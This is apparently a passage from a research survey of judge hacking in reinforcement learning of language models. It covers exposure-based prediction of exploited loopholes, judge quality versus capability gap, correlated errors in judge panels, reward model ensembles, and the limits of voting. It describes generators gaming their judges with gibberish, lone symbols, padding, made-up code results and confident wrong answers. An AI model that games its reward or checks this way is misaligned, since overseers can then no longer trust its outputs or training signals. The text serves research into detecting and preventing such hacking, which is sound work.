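Training on a judge's rewards can also produce real improvements. The best evidence is that human raters preferred the *Constitutional AI* and self-rewarding models, as described earlier. The curves from 2022 also show improvement before the decline.

Raychev and colleagues report large gains in creative writing, but only as measured by another model. This gold judge, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, was trained to predict which of two stories Reddit users had voted for, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of pairs it had not seen. They trained smaller judges on its verdicts, then used those judges to train story-writing models by online DPO. They rated the writers by Elo, which is calculated from wins and losses in pairwise comparisons. When the judge gave its verdict directly, training it before using it raised the writer's peak rating from 476 to 961.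 Increasing the judge's size kept improving the writer, even when the judge was larger than the writer.

Raychev and colleagues found that reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on fixed examples, but that judges giving direct verdicts produced higher-rated writers in seven of eight comparisons. This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues' results on reasoning. The gold judges may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues' gold judge reasoned before scoring and passed its reasoning on to the successful judges, while Raychev and colleagues' gold judge gave direct verdicts. In both studies, the more successful judges worked the same way as the gold judge, so part of their advantage may come from favoring the same writing it did. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility for their own result.

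When a different and much larger model compared the best stories from the two methods, it chose the ones from the method that used direct verdicts in 42 of 80 pairs, too close to half to show which method was better. The gold ratings also did not reflect an obvious flaw. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the direct-verdict method opened with the same line.

Which judge looks better can depend on when training stops. With a reasoning judge trained on the gold verdicts, the writer's rating peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. With an untrained reasoning judge, the rating at that step was 542. A developer who compared only the final models would prefer the untrained judge, although the trained one had produced a much better writer earlier in the run. Finding that earlier version requires a measure of quality other than the judge's score.

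Judge hacking also varies with the task and the judge. Zhou saw none on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with GRPO, using a range of judges whose weights stayed fixed. These two judges show how much the results for the smaller generator, with half a billion parameters, depended on the judge:

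| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy at step 150 | Acceptance before | Acceptance at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 33% | 2% | 62% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 33% | 33% | 47% | 58% |

The weaker judge ended up accepting everything from a generator that had almost stopped giving correct answers. Training against the stronger judge did no such damage, but it didn't improve accuracy either. Average accuracy did not rise by more than four percentage points at any stage of training in any of the 12 pairings of generator and judge.

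Wang then replaced the judges with a reward for correct answers. The larger generator, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 points, so the judges' verdicts had kept it from improving earlier. The smaller one gained 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance, so it might not have improved in a run of this length even with a perfect judge.

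## Which of a judge's flaws training finds, and how fast

A judge can accept many kinds of bad output, but a given training run may reinforce only one of them, or none. Training can reinforce a bad output only if the generator produces it and the judge accepts it. Testing the judge alone can therefore show which outputs could earn an undeserved reward, but it can't show which of them the generator will produce during training.

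### How often a mistake earns a reward

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in one number, which they call exposure. For a pattern of bad output, such as a response made up of random characters,

exposure = *N* × *p* × *m*,

where *N* is the number of responses the generator writes per training step, *p* is the share of its responses that show the pattern before training, and *m* is the judge's miss rate on that pattern. Exposure is the average number of rewards the pattern earns per step when training starts.

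Suppose the generator writes 256 responses per step, and two patterns in them can fool the judge. Pattern A appears in 2% of responses and the judge accepts it 61% of the time, so it earns 256 × 0.02 × 0.61, or about 3.1 rewards per step. Pattern B appears in 1% and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so it earns about 2.3. Training reinforces A first, although B fools the judge more reliably. A developer who tested only the judge would expect B to be the bigger problem.

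Lyu and colleagues ran this comparison twice, and training exploited A first both times. They fine-tuned a generator on examples of which 2% contained A and 1% contained B. It then produced A about 2.1% of the time and B only 0.4% to 0.6% of the time, so the exposures were further apart than in the example, at 3.3 and 1.4 in one run and 3.4 and 0.9 in the other.

### Thirty-six runs with planted patterns

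Those two runs followed a larger experiment, in which Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on mathematics problems for 300 steps with GRPO. The seven judges saw the correct answer and only had to decide whether the generator's answer matched it. The researchers measured six of the judges' accuracy on ordinary answers and found that it ranged from 93% to 99%.

The researchers took 14 patterns known to fool judges, including lone symbols, random characters and bare claims to be correct, and planted them in the generator's fine-tuning data. Each pattern replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, with a different share in each of three versions of the generator. This changed a pattern's frequency but not a judge's miss rate on it, so the researchers could test whether frequency matters. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of all answers that were wrong, showed the pattern and passed the judge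 had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 runs. The last column of the table gives the AUC for telling exploited patterns from the rest, measured on 24 of the runs:

| Measured before training | Runs where it named the first exploited pattern | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| Miss rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
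| Frequency alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | – | 0.379 |

The miss rate alone has a high AUC partly because many patterns almost never fooled a judge and were easy to rule out. Exposure helps most in choosing among the patterns that do fool a judge. An AUC below 0.5 for accuracy means training tended to exploit the more accurate judges.

When a pattern's exposure doubled, training exploited it in roughly half the time. In the main runs, training never exploited a pattern that started below 1.92 rewards per step. That threshold may not apply to other systems, because every run used the same number of responses per step and the same learning rate.

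Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions for ten further runs before starting them. Six of these runs, including the two with A and B, used only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. In all six, exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first, and exploitation began within the predicted window. However, the windows were wide (one ran from step 44 to step 153), and exploitation began earlier than the central prediction in all six runs.

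The other four runs simulated a patch by having a program reject one pattern. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of them, and the miss rate alone in none. In two of the four, the researchers blocked the pattern that the model had exploited first in the original run. This delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, after which the model exploited another pattern. Fixing a judge's flaws one at a time may therefore delay exploitation only briefly.

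In three control runs without planted patterns, the generator did not exploit the most vulnerable judge within 300 steps. The original generator had produced any of the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so their combined exposure was below 0.03 even if a judge accepted every one. The experiment is good evidence about which pattern becomes dominant once the generator produces several of them, but weak evidence about how often a small model would start producing them by itself.

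### Hard prompts and later takeovers

All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the generator had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times in eight, even patterns with exposures of up to 9.4 stayed rare.

GRPO's scaling of rewards offers an explanation. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the eight responses to a prompt, each accepted response gets an advantage of

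√( 7(1 − *q*) / 8*q* ).

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of responses to easy ones. An accepted response therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones, so an accepted bad response counted about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem. The hard and easy problems came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference.

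A pattern becomes more common during training only if the judge accepts it more often than the other responses in its group. This explains the one wrong prediction about a patched judge. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, barely more than its 26% acceptance rate for all responses at the start, and the pattern never spread.

The same rule allows one pattern to replace another. Once the first exploited pattern fills most of a group, the average acceptance rate approaches that pattern's own, and only a pattern the judge accepts more often can still become more common. In six runs, training later exploited a second pattern, and each time the judge had a higher miss rate on it than on the first. One of these second patterns had a starting exposure of only 0.89. A developer can use exposure to predict which pattern training will exploit first, but should also watch for rarer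 patterns with higher miss rates.

### An accurate judge that training exploited

Generators also fool judges with degenerate text when nobody has planted the patterns. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter generator on mathematics. A program compared each answer with the correct one, and a judge rechecked the answers the program rejected. Fine-tuning the judge raised the share of correct answers it recognised among such answers from 49% to 62%, and its precision from 68% to 73%.

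After about 450 training iterations, the rewards from the fine-tuned judge rose sharply while correctness, as assessed by GPT-4o, fell steeply. The generator was answering with single symbols or long stretches of gibberish. It did not learn to exploit the original, less accurate judge, even though that judge had also accepted many such answers in tests. Huang and colleagues suspect that their generator was not strong enough to do so.

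Exposure gives a more specific explanation. Huang and colleagues averaged over several versions of each pattern and found that lone symbols fooled the fine-tuned judge 30% of the time and the original 24%. Lyu and colleagues tested one symbol, which the fine-tuned judge accepted on 63% of problems and the original on 13%. They then trained the same three seeded generators against each judge on hard problems. The generators learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one, the only run in which the original judge had a pattern above the 1.92 threshold. An audit should therefore test the exact outputs a generator produces, because a category's average can hide a large difference.

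xVerify, a judge that returns a verdict without writing out any reasoning, did much better. When Huang and colleagues trained a generator against it, the rewards it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. They suggest that misleading text has less opportunity to influence a judge that writes no reasoning before its verdict.

### Flaws that accompany good answers

A pattern that is rare at first can also spread because it tends to appear in correct answers. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) altered a perfect checker for arithmetic so that it accepted any response containing a chosen word. When the word was a polite opening, the generator learned to add it to mostly correct solutions, and accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word was associated with programming, the generator learned to write imitation code with made-up results, and accuracy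 fell to near zero.

The researchers repeated this with many short phrases. Common phrases that usually accompanied wrong answers led to collapse, while rare ones died out. Rare phrases that accompanied correct answers often spread, because training rewarded those answers anyway. The number of mistakes the checker made at the start poorly predicted how much damage it did. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes than one that accepted them on both sides, but did more damage.

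In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) found something similar in tasks without a single right answer. The tasks involved following instructions or answering health questions, and the generator received a bonus for features such as praising its own response. Hacking began between steps 68 and 478, and earlier when the feature already tended to appear in good responses. In two of the eight settings it never began, probably because the generator seldom produced the feature.

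In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that whether a generator can exploit a judge's error matters more than how often the error occurs. Most of their evidence comes from mathematics and code.

### Judge quality or the capability gap

The judges in the experiments with planted patterns could see the correct answer. A judge without a reference answer can also accept ordinary wrong solutions, which a generator produces all the time, so how soon the generator finds a flaw by chance matters less. Researchers have proposed two explanations for how fast and how far training then exploits the judge. One is the capability gap, or how much better the judge is at the task than the generator. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the generator. The other is how well the judge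 can tell right answers from wrong ones, whatever the generator's level.

Wang designed the GSM8K experiments described earlier to compare these explanations, using 12 pairings of generator and judge. In each pairing, Wang set the judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers at the start. If *m*₀ is the judge's miss rate before training and *m* its miss rate later on, the depth of hacking is

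(*m* − *m*₀) / (1 − *m*₀).

A depth of 0 means the miss rate has not changed, and 1 means the judge accepts every wrong answer. These are the results for five judges of the half-billion-parameter generator:

| Judge | AUC before training | Miss rate before | Miss rate, steps 101–150 | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 0.67 |
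| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 0.82 |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 0.98 |

Across all 12 pairings, training tended to fool better judges less deeply. The rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). But AUC alone doesn't determine depth. The Llama judge and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge started with almost the same AUC, but training fooled the Qwen judge more deeply.

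Wang also planned two comparisons of speed, and both went against the gap explanation. The first compared a 3B judge paired with the 0.5B generator and a 7B judge paired with the 1.5B generator. The 3B judge had the larger lead over its generator, so under the gap explanation it should have taken at least as long as the 7B judge to reach a depth of 0.5. It took about 26 steps, while the 7B judge took about 90. In the second comparison, a 1.5B judge with the larger lead took about 19 steps, and a 3B judge took 37.

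These results still can't distinguish between the two explanations. Wang calculated the gap from the judge's AUC and the generator's accuracy, and with only two generators, a judge with a high AUC nearly always has a large gap too. The correlation between gap and depth was −0.30, and its difference from −0.69 could be due to chance. The experiments also included no judge that was clearly weaker than its generator, which is the case that most concerns supporters of the gap explanation. The only judge smaller than its generator solved about as many problems as the generator.

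Evidence from medical and scientific questions also suggests that the judge matters more than the gap in ability between generator and judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had judges mark answers against lists of criteria, and counted a credit as wrong if three stronger models all rejected it. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the more accurate gpt-oss-120b. They also trained generators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against GPT-4o-mini on medical questions. For all three, about 39% of newly earned credits were wrong at first, and the share rose by about 25 percentage points. If the gap in ability mattered much over this range, the larger generators should have exploited the judge more. The three stronger models are also LLM judges, so they may share some of GPT-4o-mini's errors.

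The generator's ability can still matter. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a reference-free judge's miss rate rose from 32% to 83% as the generators it checked got stronger. A stronger generator makes fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain may be harder to spot. That study tested the judge on fixed outputs and didn't train a generator against it.

### Degenerate text and fluent mistakes

The wrong answers that fooled the judges in Wang's experiments looked like normal schoolwork. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The generator correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then wrote 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 instead of 41. The 7B Qwen judge, the best in the experiment, accepted the solution with a score of 0.82 out of 1.

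Wang examined 220 accepted answers that a program had marked wrong. In 127 of them, the first error was a wrong approach, such as a missing step. Another 54 contained an arithmetic slip, 28 misread a quantity, and a few were actually correct. Arithmetic slips were about as common under the strongest Qwen judge as under the weakest, so training did not simply exploit a weak judge's poor arithmetic.

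This result probably differs from the gibberish in the other experiments largely because the judges see different information. A judge that has the correct answer can reject 31 when the answer is 41, even if the working is neat, so training mainly rewards text that disrupts the comparison.

| | Degenerate text | Fluent mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Typical judge | Sees the correct answer | Reference-free |
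| Frequency before training | Very low unless planted | High, since most wrong answers are ordinary mistakes |
| What an audit can predict | The first known pattern that training will exploit, and roughly when | Which judges training will probably fool more deeply |
| What it can't predict | Patterns missing from the test list, and all later takeovers | The exact depth or speed, or which mistakes will spread |

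It also matters whether the judge accepts the same mistake on many problems. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each. When every problem had a different accepted wrong answer, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong fell from about 13% to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same one, the share ended at 16% on average, although it varied greatly between runs. The checker's initial miss rate was the same in both cases.

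This happens because the same weights handle every problem. Each time the checker accepts a wrong answer, training makes that answer more likely on all problems, and each rejection makes it less likely. A symbol that passes on nearly every problem is therefore reinforced by nearly all of them, whereas a mistake that passes on one problem may disappear. A fluent mistake could still spread if it reflects a general habit, such as skipping a step and stating the result confidently, but the multiplication experiment did not test that.

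### What to measure before training

A useful audit for degenerate text samples the generator as well as the judge. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 responses for each combination of starting model and problem set. A pattern that never appears in a sample of this size has an exposure of at most about 0.19, far below that of any pattern that training exploited first. However, the audit covers only patterns that someone has thought to look for, and a larger model may find others.

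For fluent mistakes, the judge's AUC on the generator's own answers is the best simple predictor so far, but the evidence is limited. Wang used it to rank three new judges before training, and the ranking was correct, though a random ranking would be correct one time in six. A more complex predictor, chosen because it had worked best on earlier judges, put one of the three pairs in the wrong order.

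The kind of failure may be easier to predict than its size. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, training increased the number of times the judge wrongly gave credit but hardly changed the mix of errors behind those decisions. The most common error was accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion. Reading a sample of the judge's mistakes before training may therefore show what to look for later.

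Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tested this kind of prediction on a task where they could calculate the true reward exactly. A generator had to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. The researchers first scored several faulty judges on prepared explanations and used a short trial run to see how often each gave full marks. These measurements predicted how training would fail. When the judge did not penalize irrelevant reasons, the generator learned to pad its explanations, and the judge's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. A judge that checked only the decision soon gave every explanation full marks, so the generator learned nothing in 137 of 150 training steps. The size of the damage changed when the researchers repeated the runs with other models and settings.

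Because an audit before training leaves these questions unanswered, developers also need to check outputs during training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the training record can't show whether any accepted outputs were wrong, even if it includes every output, verdict and weight update. The record would be the same either way, because training uses only the verdicts. To tell the difference, developers need gold labels for at least some accepted outputs.

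## What several judges add to one

Gold labels are expensive, so a developer who distrusts one judge may instead add more judges and let them vote. The classic argument for this is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time and errs independently of the others, a majority vote is more accurate than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. On a yes-or-no question, three independent judges that are each right 68% of the time reach the right verdict 76% of the time, and nine reach it 87% of the time.

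This gain depends on the judges making independent errors. A majority vote is wrong only when more than half of the judges err on the same output, which is rare if their mistakes fall on different outputs. If all nine judges err on the same outputs, their vote is no more accurate than one judge's.

### Counting effective votes

A formula from survey statistics shows where a panel falls between these extremes. For each judge, mark every item in a test set with 1 if the judge got it wrong and 0 if it got it right. Let φ be the correlation between two judges' marks, averaged over all pairs of judges. A panel of *k* judges then amounts to

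*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

effective votes. The formula comes from comparing variances. If one judge's error has variance *v*, the average error of *k* judges has variance *v*(1 + (*k* − 1)φ)/*k*, while the average error of *n* independent judges has variance *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the number of effective votes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The gold label for each pair was the most common answer from 100 people. The judges' average error correlation was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Panels of five judges averaged 1.96. Adding more similarly correlated judges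 can't raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. Kohli also simulated judges that had the same error rates, including higher rates on harder pairs, but made their mistakes independently. Their majority was right about 94% of the time. This is higher than the 87% above partly because wrong votes can split between two wrong answers. Kohli calls the 22-percentage-point difference between the simulated and real panels the Condorcet gap. On two similar datasets, the real panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

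Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they would have been if the judges had made errors independently. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them, while independent judges would have been right on more than 99.9%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected for independent judges.

Some of these errors may be defensible readings, since 36 of the 51 pairs came from the third on which people disagreed most. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because the panel still amounted to only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. These errors also occurred without anyone optimising a generator against the panel.

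For a gate, what matters is how often the judges accept the same bad outputs. If two judges each have a miss rate *m*, and φ is now the correlation between their misses, both accept a bad output with probability

*m*² + φ*m*(1 − *m*).

Two judges that each miss 5% of bad outputs would miss the same 0.25% of them if their misses were independent. If their misses had a correlation of 0.391, both would miss 2.1%, more than eight times as many. Kohli's correlation comes from questions about sentences, so the correlation for a safety gate could be quite different.

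### Different developers, similar mistakes

Choosing judges from different developers reduces the correlation between their errors only slightly. In Kohli's panel, the error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The three most strongly correlated pairs were all from different families, with the highest correlation, 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the panel to 1.93 effective votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

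More complex ways of counting the votes didn't help much either. Kohli found that weighting judges by their accuracy or estimating each judge's pattern of errors closed at most 11% of the Condorcet gap. Weighting judges by their correlations closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, enlarged the panel to 32 models and still found only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes on the same kinds of question. A different panel of 32 provided 1.7 effective votes when it classified 1,000 online comments as toxic or not, a task closer to safety. Other measures gave higher counts. On the sentence tasks, for example, the panel reproduced the full spread of human opinion as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen human labels would.

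Li and colleagues also found that the most accurate judges don't necessarily make the best panel. They started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two. The best replacements raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and a measure of its diversity by 25% to 56%. The removed models ranked among the top six individually, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. The researchers chose the replacements and measured the gains on the same questions, so gains on new questions would probably be smaller.

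Shared mistakes also distort comparisons between generators. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) studied judges that mark other models' answers against their own. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer that matches its own, so it overstates the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own developer. Using a different kind of judge may not prevent shared mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with two "decision models", a separate class of judging model, and found that the two kinds made correlated errors.

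### Majority, veto and average

A panel needs a rule for combining its judges' verdicts. Under majority voting, it accepts an output if more than half of the judges do. Under an any-judge veto, it accepts an output only if all of them do.

Suppose three judges each miss 30% of bad outputs and wrongly reject 10% of good ones. The table compares two cases. In the first, the judges miss bad outputs independently. In the second, a fifth of the bad outputs have a flaw no judge can detect, and each judge independently misses one in eight of the rest, so its overall miss rate is still 30%. Wrong rejections are independent in both cases.

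| Rule | Miss rate, independent misses | Miss rate, shared blind spot | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 22% | 23% | 3% |
| Any-judge veto | 3% | 20% | 27% |

If the judges miss bad outputs independently of each other, the veto stops nearly all bad outputs. If they share a blind spot, the veto misses only about three percentage points fewer bad outputs than the majority vote does, but it still rejects more than a quarter of good outputs.

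When judges return scores, a system can average them and pass the output if the average reaches a threshold. The error rates depend on the threshold and on how far apart the scores are. One judge that badly overrates an output can raise the average above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.95 pass on average, although a majority vote would reject the output. Scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9 pass under both rules, but would fail if any single judge could veto the output.

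Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, compared voting rules on feedback that models had written about 366 faulty student programs. Fourteen models acted as judges, and people had labelled the feedback written by six models. Majority voting missed 80.8% of the bad feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four judges called it bad lowered the miss rate to 69.1%, with a false-alarm rate of 4.5%. About 7.5% of all the feedback was bad, and at these rates about 5.5% of what the panel accepted would still be bad.

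Gemini 2.5 Pro alone separated good feedback from bad better than the whole panel did. It missed 46.5% of bad items and rejected 16.2% of good ones, so its discrimination was 0.37, compared with 0.26 for the panel's four-vote veto. Setting the veto at four votes also required human labels, because Jain and colleagues chose the number that gave the most accurate estimates of the generators' quality.

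*Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) tested the any-judge veto on database queries. Ullah and Serwadda ran each of 492 queries on ten databases to see which were correct, then tried every possible panel of six open models. The best single judge had a discrimination just below 0.4, and the best pairs and trios did slightly better. Panels of four or five accepted far fewer wrong queries but also rejected more correct ones. Panels of the same size varied considerably in performance, and a panel that worked well for one generator could work badly for another. The results for individual generators are uncertain, though, because each wrote only 82 queries and the strongest got few of them wrong.

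### The case for a panel

The usual argument for panels comes from *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024). A panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge across six datasets, showed less bias towards its members' own outputs, and cost less than a seventh as much.

Kohli argues that the two results are compatible because Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge, which a panel beats by cancelling out its members' quirks. The best judge is harder to beat, but a developer needs gold labels to identify it. Without them, a panel is a reasonable way to avoid relying on a bad judge.

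Some judges are stricter than others, and a panel can even out the difference. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), Gemini as a judge passed 41.7% of items, GPT-5.4 passed 53.6% and Claude passed 63.5%. A majority vote makes the result depend less on which judge a developer chooses. The second judge tends to help most. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) measured bias in sentiment and toxicity ratings with one to five judges, and adding the second reduced it most.

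In *LLMAdBench* (2026), one judge trained on human preferences outperformed a majority vote of eight judges without special training. The judges predicted which of two responses containing advertising people would prefer, with ties allowed. The majority was right 48% of the time in one condition and 50% in the other. The single judge, an 8-billion-parameter model, did significantly better in both.

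### Ensembles of reward models

Optimisation makes shared mistakes more serious because it searches for outputs that the whole panel overrates. Researchers first studied this with ensembles of reward models.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the 2022 experiments of Gao and colleagues with five reward models in place of one. The five had the same starting model and training data and differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, the researchers reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among people. They tried three ways of combining the scores:

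- the average;
- the lowest score, which works like a veto;
- the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the five.

In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses, using either the lowest score or the penalised average prevented any fall in the gold reward. Using the plain average did not prevent a fall when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods also needed a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality.

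In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion using mostly human-labelled data. They repeated the initial training of a language model five times with different seeds, then made five reward models from each version. Reward models from different initial training runs disagreed more and made better ensembles. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model preferred the summaries selected by a single reward model to the starting model's 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their initial training and to 90% with one whose members did not.

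Some flaws survived because every member of the ensemble shared them. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a model to be helpful, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Models trained to summarise well wrote summaries twice as long as before. Models trained for factual accuracy instead wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which presumably left less to get wrong.

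Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, explain both the benefit and the limit. In a simplified version of their argument, reward model *i* gives an output the score

*r*ᵢ = *r* + *b* + *e*ᵢ,

where *r* is the true reward, *b* is an error that all the models share, and *e*ᵢ is the model's own error, which is zero on average. Averaging many models makes the *e*ᵢ cancel out but leaves *b* unchanged.

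An error shared by every reward model can have a large effect. In the ideal solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength λ, an output's probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(score/λ). If every reward model overrates an output by 1 point and λ is 0.25, the overrating alone multiplies the output's weight by exp(4), or about 55. Adding more reward models with the same error doesn't reduce this factor.

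### Hacked answers fool other judges

A generator trained against one judge might learn tricks that work only on that judge, in which case a panel would catch them. Zhou tested this with the grade-school answers from Qwen3-4B, the model trained on its own verdicts. Judges that had played no part in the training assessed its answers from before and after:

| Judge | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | Discrimination after |
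|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65% | 91% | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.17 |
| Panel: the first three must all accept | 44% | 55% | 0.09 |

The hacked answers fooled every judge more often than the original answers did. The panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers, only slightly fewer than the 57% its strictest member accepted alone. If the three judges had made their mistakes independently, the panel would have accepted 47%. The 55% comes from the most favourable of three training runs, and the average after training was 65%.

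Even before training, the panel was stricter than the original judge but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It missed 44% of wrong answers, compared with the judge's 65%, but rejected 25% of correct answers, compared with 4%, so both had a discrimination of 0.31.

The result also held when Zhou had Qwen3-4B judge the answers of a Gemma generator. In two runs where the generator had learned to fool its own judge, Qwen's miss rate rose from 35% to 62% and 64%. In a run without judge hacking, it fell to 31%.

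Letting any one judge veto a program worked better on ordinary programming mistakes, which no one had optimised to fool the judges. The strictest of three judges accepted 26% of the faulty programs, and the panel accepted 16%. That is a useful reduction, but still 2.4 times the rate expected if the judges' errors were independent.

### Training against the whole panel

Zhou then used the panel's unanimous acceptance as the training reward. In three runs tested on 128 questions, the panel's average miss rate rose from 41% to 73%, its discrimination fell from 0.36 to 0.06, and the generator's accuracy didn't change. Qwen3-14B, which was not part of the reward, accepted 56% of the wrong answers before training and 85% after. It is a larger relative of one of the panel's members, so this is weaker evidence about how an unrelated judge would do.

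Averaging the judges' scores fails in a similar way. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, rewarded a generator according to the probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether the generator's solution was correct. The generator, Qwen3-4B-Base, first evaluated its own work. Its accuracy on grade-school problems rose from about 30% to over 90%, but collapsed with much longer training while the reward kept rising.

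The researchers then averaged the scores of four evaluators: the generator itself and models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The generator had learned to produce empty forms of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

### Why voting can't remove a shared flaw

Zhou proves that, under certain assumptions, no ordinary voting rule can solve this problem. The proof has four assumptions:

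- Each wrong answer has a level of plausibility, *s*, that influences every judge.
- The probability that judge *i* accepts the answer, *q*ᵢ(*s*), never falls as *s* rises.
- At any given level of *s*, the judges decide independently.
- The voting rule is monotone, which means that changing a judge's verdict from reject to accept can never change the panel's verdict from accept to reject. The panel also accepts whenever all its judges do.

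Majority votes and vetoes are both monotone. In the proof, each judge gets a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts the answer if the number is no greater than *q*ᵢ(*s*). If *s* rises while the numbers stay fixed, every judge that accepted before still accepts, so a monotone panel can't switch from accepting to rejecting. Averaged over the random numbers, the panel's probability of accepting a wrong answer therefore never falls as the answer becomes more plausible. This probability is also at least as high as the probability that all the judges accept, so the panel is almost certain to accept when every judge is.

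Take three judges that each accept 10% of clumsy wrong answers and 90% of polished ones. A generator starts with equal numbers of each, and training makes all its wrong answers polished:

| Rule | Miss rate before training | Miss rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 50% | 90% |
| Majority of three | 50% | 97% |
| Any-judge veto | 37% | 73% |

The veto is still the strictest rule, but its miss rate roughly doubles. Majority voting does worse than a single judge because the other judges outvote the occasional one that rejects a polished answer.

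The first assumption is the most questionable. Judges can respond to different features, so an answer that looks better to one may look worse to another. In Zhou's panel, the judges' acceptances of wrong answers correlated at only 0.29 to 0.38 after training, so plausibility was probably not the only influence on their verdicts. The third assumption favours an any-judge veto, since any further agreement among the judges would raise the veto's miss rate.

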